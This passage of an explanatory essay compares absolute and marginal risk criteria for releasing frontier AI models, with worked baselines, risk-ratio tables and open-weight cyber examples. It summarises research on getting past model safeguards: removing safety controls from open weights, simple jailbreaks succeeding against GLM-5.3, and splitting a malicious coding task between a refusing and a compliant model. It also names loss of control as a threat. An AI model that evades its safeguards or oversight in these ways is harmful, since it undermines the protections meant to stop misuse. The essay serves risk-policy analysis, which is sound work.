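# When absolute and marginal risk criteria for AI models give opposite verdicts

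## The two questions a release decision can ask

A developer or regulator deciding whether a new artificial intelligence (AI) model is safe enough to release can ask how dangerous the model is, or how much danger it adds to what already exists. An absolute criterion rules out release if the model's danger exceeds a fixed ceiling, while a marginal criterion rules it out if the added danger is too large. The two criteria often give the same verdict, but when they differ, the choice between them determines whether the model is released.

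### Release forms and safeguards

The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats the release of such a model as a "go/no-go" decision and points out that a company making it necessarily accepts some risk. In its example, a company that deploys a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's instructions. The two harms that developers and regulators fear most are catastrophic misuse of this kind and loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight and does large-scale damage on its own.

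A developer deciding whether to release a model can also choose how. In an open-weight release, it publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Or it can keep the weights on its own servers and give people hosted access through a website or a programming interface, perhaps to a few selected customers first. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that once the weights are released, the developer can't take the model back, see how people use it, or stop them from training away its refusals. Even limits on who receives the weights are hard to enforce, as Meta found with its LLaMA 1 model in March 2023. A developer that hosts its model can, at least in theory, restrict or block a malicious user, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted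 models are therefore safe, since their protections also fail.

Those protections, called safeguards, limit misuse or theft of a model. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers that screen what users type and what the model returns, monitoring, identity checks, and security around the weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layered protections, so that others remain if one fails, with safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI has held back one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Safeguards also cost money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Many safeguards work only while the developer hosts the model,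 because a person who has downloaded the weights can run them without the classifier.

### Frontier safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul the next year, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that thirteen organisations had a published framework by October 2025.

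These policies cover a narrow range of harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, concerns capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Most frameworks have an if-then structure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, breaks it into two steps. First, the developer tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, meaning it has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without extra safeguards. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and then judges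 whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI went through these steps in 2026. Its *Path to Astra*, published that September, announced that the Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that with suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every stage. Meeting the threshold required OpenAI to put stronger safeguards in place but did not rule out release. Constantin had reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

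Developers use capability thresholds as a substitute for risk estimates, which they would rather have. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and older industries set limits on it directly. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

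Nobody can confidently produce such a figure for a frontier model. Suppose testers establish that a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. To turn this into a yearly probability of a man-made pandemic, they would also need to know how many people want to cause one, how many of them would use the model, what other skills and materials they lack, and how often the police would catch them. Koessler and colleagues argue that such knowledge is missing partly because there are few past incidents to learn from and researchers poorly understand how AI systems work and why they fail. They add that the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers and vulnerabilities. Two years later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still found a lack of stable scientific consensus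 in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

A developer can give the model tasks and see whether it completes them. That is the practical reason for capability thresholds, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the most common approach in frontier safety frameworks. These thresholds use capability as a substitute for risk. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that companies were mostly asking whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and paying less attention to how likely this was. That can make a threshold too strict, for example when society has improved its defences. A threshold can also be too low or too high because nobody has worked out what level of risk it corresponds to.

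Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. The first step is the easiest to skip. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance, largely because the company had not stated the maximum risk it would accept in each domain.

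### What each criterion has going for it

An absolute criterion accepts a model only if its risk, or the total risk in the world, is below a fixed ceiling. A company that commits to a ceiling in advance will find it harder to decide, after seeing the test results, that a somewhat higher risk is acceptable. It also cannot excuse itself by pointing to a careless rival. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of a biology laboratory whose security is so poor that it has a 1% chance every month of causing a global pandemic. Under an absolute criterion, that laboratory is unacceptable however many others are just as careless. But a ceiling is useful only to someone who can estimate the relevant risk, and making that estimate is the hard part for frontier AI.

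Under a marginal criterion, a model is acceptable only if it adds little risk beyond a stated baseline. The baseline might be a world without modern AI or one that includes the models people can already use, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify which they mean. The criterion is appealing because it tracks what the release decision changes. If an attacker could do the same damage with a model already on his computer, withholding another one does not protect his victims.

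Marginal risk is also usually easier to measure. Williams and colleagues explain that the absolute probability of a catastrophe is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, but a comparison can be meaningful even when both probabilities are uncertain. A tester can give one group of people a model and another group only a web search, set both the same task, and measure the difference in their results, which is the model's uplift. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies of this general kind, which found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack compared with the internet. Those results apply to the models of early 2024 and don't show whether the same is true of later ones.

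Marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk, but this advantage is easy to overstate. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model, not how much more likely a catastrophe becomes. To estimate the change in likelihood from the study's results, an evaluator needs the same missing facts about attackers and defences. The comparison is even harder when the baseline is a competitor's model because, as Williams and colleagues note, companies often lack reliable information about what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work.

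The choice may depend partly on the kind of harm. For risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think it is usually better to set limits on the increase in risk. They contrast these with risks that AI creates, such as a system going rogue, which have no earlier level of harm to subtract.

### How marginal risk entered AI policy

The practice of judging a new technology against what already exists predates AI policy. European transport regulators have a principle called GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the state of the art. In AI, the idea gained ground through the debate over open-weight models. In an early policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), Bommasani, Kapoor and others invited practitioners to compare the risk of open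 models with that of closed models or pre-existing technologies.

Kapoor and colleagues developed this into a method in February 2024, when the US Department of Commerce was due to report to the President on models with widely available weights and the EU had just negotiated a partial exemption for open models in its AI Act. They argued that researchers kept reaching different conclusions because their studies compared open models with different things, or with nothing. For example, one study had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was available on the internet.

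Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing the marginal risk of open models in six steps. An analyst first describes the threat and the people behind it, then the risk that exists without open models, then the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low at the time for automated detection of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, since open image models could be tuned to depict a specific person and few defences looked plausible.

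Kapoor and colleagues wrote that their method was not a complete framework for release decisions, because it cannot weigh the added risk against the added benefits. They also wrote that it does not cover dangers nobody has yet thought of, and they left out scenarios in which AI systems seize control. A company that relies on marginal risk to decide whether to release a model with loss-of-control risks is therefore using the concept outside the area they designed it for.

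### Static standards and marginal assessment

By June 2025, companies were addressing this question in their own frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum described two approaches that developers weigh. Under a static historical standard, a developer fixes its risk thresholds at some date, such as 2023, and never adjusts them. Under marginal assessment, the developer considers what a model adds beyond what is already possible at the time of release.

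The Forum finds fault with both. A static standard could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, and the Forum doubts that developers could keep to one without industry-wide or international rules. It also doesn't adjust as threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. Marginal assessment does adjust, but it is open to what the Forum calls "risk creep". In a hypothetical case, if a rule let each model add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, ten models that each added slightly less would together raise it by almost a full point without any developer breaking the rule. An irresponsible company can also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

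A static standard mainly burdens the developer that keeps to it, while risk creep burdens the public. An association of developers would naturally worry about the burden on developers, but there is also a safety concern if strictness lets the least careful company take the lead. The Forum did not choose between the two approaches, and its members' frameworks mix them in various ways.

A static standard can differ from an absolute criterion. For example, a developer can ask how much a model adds to the risk that existed in 2023, which is a marginal question. But because that baseline never moves, the standard does not become more lenient as other dangerous models appear, and in this respect it works like a fixed limit.

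### Three cases in which the criteria conflict

A developer wants to publish the weights of a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon, and several open-weight models with similar abilities are already available. An absolute criterion rules out release because the model is dangerous, while a marginal criterion may allow it because release would add almost no danger beyond what the existing models already pose.

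Releasing another developer's model would make a catastrophe many times more likely, though still very improbable. The total risk would stay well below the absolute criterion's ceiling, but a marginal criterion based on the relative increase in risk would rule out the release.

The last case is a model with a dangerous capability that no earlier model has had, so all of its risk is marginal. That risk may be below the limit set by an absolute criterion but exceed the increase a marginal criterion allows. Once the model is released, the same risk can become part of the baseline for every later model.

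## Four quantities behind the words absolute and marginal

People use "absolute" for both the danger of a single model and the danger in the world as a whole. They use "marginal" for both the size of an increase in danger and the factor by which the danger multiplies. So two people can agree on every fact about a release, agree that marginal risk is the right test, and still disagree about whether the model passes. Giving the four quantities separate names removes much of this confusion.

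### One catastrophe, one year

All four quantities concern the same catastrophe over the same period. Koessler and colleagues explain why a limit on risk depends on which harms it covers and over what period. The fewer kinds of harm a limit covers, the stricter it should be, because each kind makes up only part of the overall risk. For example, the US space industry used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced these with a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the three combined, which allows about the same total risk.

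For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a twelve-month period may fit the yearly business cycle. They add that a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so the harm from releasing a model could fall outside that period. A yearly probability is therefore more informative if it covers a year late enough for attackers to have had time to use the model.

Naming one catastrophe also keeps the severity constant, so the two sides of a comparison can differ only in probability. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate AI risk continually, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm, so an outcome counts for more if it is more likely or worse.

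### Total risk and stand-alone risk

Total risk, or W, is the yearly probability of the catastrophe from all sources after the release. If the catastrophe is a pandemic started with a man-made pathogen, W covers attackers who use the new model, other models or no AI.

Stand-alone risk, or S, is how much the model would add to the yearly probability if it were the only modern AI model in the world. Suppose the probability would be 1 in 10,000 without modern AI and 1 in 100 with this model alone. Then S = 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099.

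The word "absolute" can mean either W or S. Williams and colleagues define absolute risk as the total amount of risk, which is W, but in a footnote they refer to the absolute risk "associated with a model", which is closer to S. Ziosi and colleagues mean W when they warn that absolute risk could increase across the whole AI ecosystem without anyone detecting it. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* asks how likely "your AI system" is to lead to millions of deaths, which is a question about S.

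S also depends on how the developer releases the model. *CENTRY* stresses that a model's risk can change with the conditions of deployment. The same weights would have a lower S behind a classifier that blocks most dangerous requests than if the public could download them.

Because W includes every source of danger, it is normally at least as large as S. It could be smaller only if other AI models reduced the danger, for instance by helping defenders more than attackers. Otherwise, any model that meets a ceiling on W also meets the same ceiling on S, but a model can meet the ceiling on S even when W is already far above it.

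### Added risk and the risk ratio

Added risk (D) is the total risk with the release minus the total risk without it. The risk ratio (R) is the total risk with the release divided by the total risk without it. If a release would raise the total yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, D is 2 in 1,000 and R is 3.

A rule that allows no increase in risk, such as the European transport principle GAMAB, can use either D or R, since D is zero exactly when R is one. The choice matters once a rule allows some increase. If R may be as high as 2, a release may double the risk. That permits an extra 1 in 100 when the baseline is 1 in 100, but only an extra 1 in 100 million when the baseline is 1 in 100 million.

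Developers' policies rarely make clear which number they mean. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that all the thresholds then in use described the uplift that matters as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that developers had to use judgement because these words were ambiguous. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, allows the company to lower its safeguards in some circumstances if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". An increase from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million multiplies the risk by 100 and adds about 1 in a million to it, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it is meaningful or negligible.

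Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases as differences. They point out that if deaths from heart attacks and shark attacks both rose by 5%, the rise in heart-attack deaths would be far worse. In a hypothetical country where heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year and sharks kill one, a 5% rise means 5,000 more heart-attack deaths a year and one more shark death every twenty years. The percentage is useful only to someone who also knows the starting figure. Koessler and colleagues call an increase stated as a difference "absolute", as opposed to relative, so the word has a third meaning in which it describes D.

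The ratio has a practical advantage because testers can estimate it without knowing how many attackers there are. If an uplift study finds that a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and the model doesn't change how many people try, R is about 2 whether there are many attempts or few. But D depends heavily on the number of attempts. With one attempt a year, the model adds about 1 in 100 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. With one attempt every thousand years, it adds about 1 in 100,000. A tester who knows only the ratio can't tell these situations apart, although most people would want to treat them very differently.

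### Stand-alone risk is also an increase

S and D both measure how much risk a model adds to a baseline world. The baseline for D is the world at the time of release, including every model already available, while the baseline for S is a world without modern AI. People who call S absolute and D marginal are therefore largely disagreeing about what to compare the model with.

Some researchers call this kind of quantity marginal. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of a scenario when nobody uses large language models, based on historical frequencies, past cases and expert review. It then estimates how much risk the use of these models adds, and calls this marginal risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes the same approach to attacks ranging from phishing to espionage. It represents the attacks with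 a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events with a probability for each, and calculates marginal risk by assuming that every attacker makes full use of AI. Applied to a single model, either method would estimate S.

*marginal risk is bs* objects that marginal risk lets a developer take everyone else's dangerous systems as given and feel responsible only for the risk its own system adds. That describes D fairly, and whether it is a good objection depends on one's view of responsibility. The objection doesn't apply to the two methods above, because their baseline contains no dangerous AI systems.

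S can be much larger than D. In the discussion under the same LessWrong post, one participant imagines three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The probability of at least one disaster is 99.2%, since the chance that all three avoid it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Without one of them, the probability would still be 96%. Each developer therefore has an S of 80% but a D of only 3.2 percentage points, because the other two would probably cause a disaster anyway, even though no two developers share an attacker or accident. D is about 31 times lower than the total in this example, which the participant gives in disagreement with another's argument that the marginal risk from one developer should be only three to ten times lower because there are only three to ten frontier developers.

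### Six possible baselines

A world without modern AI is one of at least six baselines a developer might choose. It usually gives the largest increase, because everything that AI makes possible is attributed to the new model. It also suits uplift studies in which the comparison group has only a web search. It can be hard to tell whether a policy uses this baseline. For example, Amazon's framework compares a model with "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", and Williams and colleagues note that this might include other AI models.

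A developer can also compare the model with what was possible in a fixed past year. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model's risk before safeguards. This is close to the baseline without modern AI, but people could already use chatbots in 2023.

Evaluators can also compare a new model with the developer's previous one. Williams and colleagues give the example of the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This kind of comparison isolates what the upgrade adds, which helps in deciding whether old tests still apply. But it can make a long series of upgrades look harmless if each is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

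Rivals' hosted models are a more controversial baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published framework referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to their competitors' models. Such a comparison depends on how much help an attacker can actually get from the rival's model. If the model's safeguards work, that may be much less than the model is capable of giving. The baseline can also fall later, because the rival can improve its safeguards or withdraw the model.

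That is not possible with the best open-weight model, since anyone who has downloaded it can keep it. Microsoft's framework compares a new model with a set of tools that includes open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open releases with both existing tools and proprietary models, and reports that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. If a proprietary model's safeguards stop attackers from using it, it is a weak baseline for an open release, because the open release would give attackers something they don't have.

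Finally, a developer might include in its baseline the models that it expects others to release soon. Koessler and colleagues find it unclear whether risk estimates should do this, and they warn that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. This baseline also depends on the developer's own forecast, and the developer has an incentive to overestimate the danger of its rivals' future models because that makes its own D appear smaller.

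In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen describe two baselines. The "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. The "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed safety policies in 2025 and found that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use. Some of those policies, including OpenAI's, have since changed or are about to. A claim of "low marginal risk" is hard to interpret without a stated baseline, because a model that duplicates existing ones can add almost no risk relative to a post-AI baseline and a great deal relative to a pre-AI one.

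Alaga and Chen worry mainly about a shift towards post-AI baselines, which would allow the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum describes. A limit on R doesn't prevent risk creep either. If the risk started at 1 in 100 million and each release doubled it, seventeen releases would raise it above 1 in 1,000. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state their baseline, be more transparent about the factors that determine risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

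### Limits and verdicts in the three cases

Setting a limit for each quantity shows how they lead to different decisions. The limits used here are invented for illustration because actual policies offer little guidance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that developers typically describe the risk they will tolerate with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and do not specify what would meet or violate the standard. In this illustration, W and S can be at most 1 in 1,000, D at most 1 in 10,000, and R at most 2.

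A real regulator might well be stricter. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Those limits apply to particular activities and installations, so they can't be compared directly with a ceiling on total risk worldwide.

The probabilities in the three cases are also invented. In Case 1, the yearly probability of the catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000 without modern AI. Existing open-weight models have raised it to 1 in 100, and releasing another model with the same abilities does not change it. If the new model were the only one, it would have raised the probability by the same amount as the existing models did, so S is 0.0099. D is 0 and R is 1, assuming the new model gives attackers nothing extra, which is rarely exactly true of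 real models.

In Case 2, the release raises the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million. No earlier AI model contributes to the danger, so the baseline is the same with or without existing AI. S and D are both 0.00000099, or about 1 in a million, and R is 100.

In Case 3, the catastrophe is impossible before the release and has a yearly probability of 5 in 10,000 after it. This could be a harm that only AI creates, such as a system escaping human control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats loss of control as a special case with no baseline. S and D are both 5 in 10,000, and R is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

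| Quantity and illustrative limit | Case 1: duplicate of open models | Case 2: tiny baseline | Case 3: new capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability without modern AI | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0 |
| Yearly probability just before release | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 0 |
| Total risk W, at most 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100: reject | 1 in a million: accept | 5 in 10,000: accept |
| Stand-alone risk S, at most 1 in 1,000 | 0.0099: reject | about 1 in a million: accept | 5 in 10,000: accept |
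| Added risk D, at most 1 in 10,000 | 0: accept | about 1 in a million: accept | 5 in 10,000: reject |
| Risk ratio R, at most 2 | 1: accept | 100: reject | undefined: no verdict |

In Case 2, a regulator that limits D would accept the model and one that limits R would reject it, although both could describe their rule as a marginal criterion. Absolute and marginal criteria conflict in this case only if "marginal" means the ratio. In Case 3, a limit on R cannot be applied. A regulator could treat the ratio as infinite, but it would then have to reject every model that creates a new danger, even if the danger has a probability of 1 in a trillion.

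Changing the baseline can reverse a verdict even when the model stays the same. If the regulator in Case 1 measures the increase from a world without modern AI, the new model adds 0.0099 instead of nothing and the ratio is 100 instead of 1, so the model fails both marginal tests. Its ratio is then the same as that of the model in Case 2, though it adds ten thousand times as much risk. The comparison of heart attacks and shark attacks illustrates this problem.

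The verdicts in Case 3 depend more on the chosen limits than those in Cases 1 and 2. In Case 1, the added risk is zero, which would pass any limit on D, and S is almost ten times its ceiling. In Case 2, the model would fail any limit on R below 100. In Case 3, S and D are equal, so the two tests disagree only because the limit on D is ten times stricter than the limit on S. The usual reason for the stricter limit is risk creep. Starting from zero, ten releases that each just met the limit on D would bring the total to about the ceiling on W. Someone who expected only one or two such releases would have less reason to set the limit on D so low.

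### Why a ceiling on total risk cannot decide a single release

W matters most to the public, because a catastrophe is just as bad for its victims if each model contributed only a little. But a developer can't decide whether to release a particular model from a ceiling on W alone. In Case 1, the total risk is 1 in 100 whether or not the new model is released, which is ten times the ceiling. A rule that forbade any release while the total risk was above the ceiling would stop this model, but it would also stop a translation model that nobody could use in an attack. It would even stop a model that halved the risk to 1 in 200 by helping hospitals detect outbreaks early, because 1 in 200 is still above the ceiling.

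Below the ceiling, the result can depend on the order of release. Suppose W is 4 in 10,000 and two developers each have a model that would add 5 in 10,000 by helping a different group of attackers. The first model released brings the total to 9 in 10,000 and passes. The second would bring it to 14 in 10,000, so it fails, although it is no more dangerous than the first.

A breach of the ceiling shows that the danger in the world is too high, which may give governments a reason to restrict laboratory materials, improve vaccines or require stronger safeguards on hosted models. To decide whether a particular model may be released, a regulator also needs a quantity that depends on that model, such as S or D.

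## A dangerous model that duplicates open models

The model in Case 1 could help a small group make a biological weapon, but it duplicates existing open-weight models. Its stand-alone risk (S) is far above the absolute criterion's ceiling, while its added risk (D) is zero if it gives attackers no help they don't already have.

The argument for release has three premises:

1. Anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous capability.
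2. The people who would misuse the new model can use the existing one instead, and would do so.
3. Withholding the new model would deprive honest users of benefits.

If the first two premises are true, withholding the model prevents no harm. If the third is also true, withholding it makes the world worse. Someone might still object that a developer should not supply a dangerous tool just because others do, but that objection is about responsibility. The argument about consequences is valid, so the dispute is over whether its premises are true of a particular model.

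### What attackers can already download

Open-weight models already provide the capability for some kinds of cyberattack. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* ranks as the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing. Z.ai followed it in August with GLM-5.3. According to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks for six Firefox releases. A published fix reveals the flaw it corrects, so an attacker who works quickly can exploit that flaw before users receive the update. A developer with a second model of this kind could truthfully say that attackers can already download one.

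The claim is harder to establish for biological weapons. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models in its comparison. But a model can answer sensitive questions without being able to guide someone through making a weapon.

It also matters whether attackers can use the existing model. The safety nonprofit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with two hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind them on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. GLM-5.2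 might look like a near-duplicate if only capabilities are compared, but it offers new help to attackers whom Claude refuses.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) similarly conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, even though it was not the first model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also had such abilities, but Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders in April 2026. In the researchers' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and benefits from the paper's conclusion, but SaferAI, a nonprofit, found a similar gap in safeguards with GLM-5.2.

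Z.ai did not present GLM-5.3 as a harmless duplicate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. So Z.ai's case for release rested at least partly on testing the model itself.

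The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, says that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. It recommends the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the best closed models, standardised evaluation for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below them. This scale could be too lenient, because an open model well below the best closed models could still be the most dangerous one that an attacker can run on their own hardware.

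### Whether attackers would switch

Suppose an existing open model is dangerous and just as capable as the new one. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for misuse risk to stay the same: attackers must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They wrote about a company that lowers its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, but the conditions apply equally to a company that publishes weights.

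An attacker may not know that an existing model could help him. Williams and colleagues suggest that he might choose a famous model over a more capable but obscure one. If a well-known company publishes a model as dangerous as the obscure one, the new model may reach people who would never have found the other. They call the awareness condition questionable. The condition has become easier to satisfy for hacking, since government institutes and news outlets now publicly identify the most capable open models. But nobody has good data on which models potential terrorists have heard of.

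Williams and colleagues think switching between models is probably easy in most cases, though models differ in how much computing power they need and how easily people can connect them to other software. Someone used to a hosted chatbot may also find an open model difficult to set up. Concordia AI and Z.ai point out in their framework that running and modifying the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. If an existing model needs a rack of specialised chips and a new one with the same test scores runs on a gaming computer, the new model is not a duplicate for an attacker who owns only a gaming computer, because they couldn't run the existing one on it.

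Switching can also be easier than the technical difficulties suggest. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users can remove an open model's safety controls. Once one capable team has done this and published the result, everyone else can simply download it. If such a copy of the existing model is already circulating, an attacker loses little when a developer withholds the new one.

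Williams and colleagues consider only the third condition, that attackers gain nothing from combining models, unlikely to hold. They rely on an early experiment in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). The experiment's premise is that many malicious tasks have a hard but innocent part and an easy but malicious part. An attacker can give the hard part to a capable model that refuses malicious requests, and the malicious part to a weaker model that doesn't.

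Jones and colleagues tested this on 300 programming tasks that each required a working script with a deliberate security flaw. The capable model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote a secure script without being told about the flaw, and the weaker model, Llama 2 70B, then added the flaw. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Claude alone never succeeded, because it refused, and Llama alone succeeded about 2% of the time. When the attacker split the task into the same two steps but used Llama for both, the success rate was 3%. Splitting the task made little difference by itself, so the gain came from using two different models.

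These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and one language model wrote the tasks while another graded the answers. Jones and colleagues used automated grading because having experts label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to current models, but the jump from 3% to 43% is too large for some grading errors to erase. Combining models also didn't always help. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25% of the time alone and 24% with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model in the experiment.

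The experiment is weaker evidence against releasing an exact duplicate than it first appears. Jones and colleagues note that combining copies of one model is the same as using that model alone. An attacker gains from combining models when they have different strengths, such as when one is better at planning an experiment and another at finding out why it failed. So an exact duplicate would add nothing in this way, but a model that only matches the overall score might add a lot. Two companies that train models on different data are unlikely to produce exact copies.

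### How exact the duplicate must be

Overlap is the share of a model's stand-alone risk that would exist anyway because the same people could use models already available. The remaining share is new, so

D = S × (1 − overlap).

In Case 1, S is 0.0099 and the illustrative limit on D is 0.0001, or 1.01% of S. The release therefore fails unless the overlap is about 99% or higher, meaning that no more than about 1% of its stand-alone risk is new. The table shows the results for other shares, using the same invented figures.

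| Share of stand-alone risk that is new | Added risk D | Verdict if D may be at most 1 in 10,000 | Risk ratio R | Verdict if R may be at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | accept | 1.00 | accept |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | accept, just | 1.01 | accept |
| 5% | about 5 in 10,000 | reject | 1.05 | accept |
| 20% | about 20 in 10,000 | reject | 1.20 | accept |
| 100% | 99 in 10,000 | reject | 1.99 | accept |

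The limit on the risk ratio never rules out this model. Even if the model helped an entirely separate group of attackers, it would raise the total risk from 1 in 100 to 1.99 in 100, just short of double. Existing models already pose so much risk that a ratio limit allows another model as dangerous as all of them together. A regulator that wants to allow duplicates but stop other dangerous models can't rely on R here.

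The more dangerous a model is, the more closely it must duplicate open models to stay within a limit on D. An overlap of 90% would be enough if S were 1 in 1,000, but the overlap would have to be at least 99.8% if S were 5 in 100. Since the illustrative ceiling on S is 1 in 1,000, the absolute and marginal criteria can give opposite verdicts on a duplicate only when the overlap is above 90%.

Small effects can use up the last 1%. Suppose 3% of the stand-alone risk comes from attackers who would hear about the new model but not the existing one. D is then about 3 in 10,000, three times the limit. Or suppose every attacker knows about both models, but one in ten can combine them to become 20% more likely to succeed. If all the attackers were equally dangerous to begin with, this adds 2% to the risk from existing models, or about 2 in 10,000.

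No existing test can distinguish 99% overlap from 97%. Testers can compare benchmark scores, but a two-point difference doesn't mean that 2% of the risk is new, and the scores are often uncertain by several points. When a developer says its model adds no risk, it can usually mean only that it has found no difference. The outcome may therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. Almost no dangerous model will pass if the developer must show that the overlap is at least 99%, but almost every plausible duplicate will pass if a regulator must show that the overlap is lower. A looser limit on D would make the result less sensitive to small errors in the overlap estimate, but each duplicate could then add more risk.

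### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

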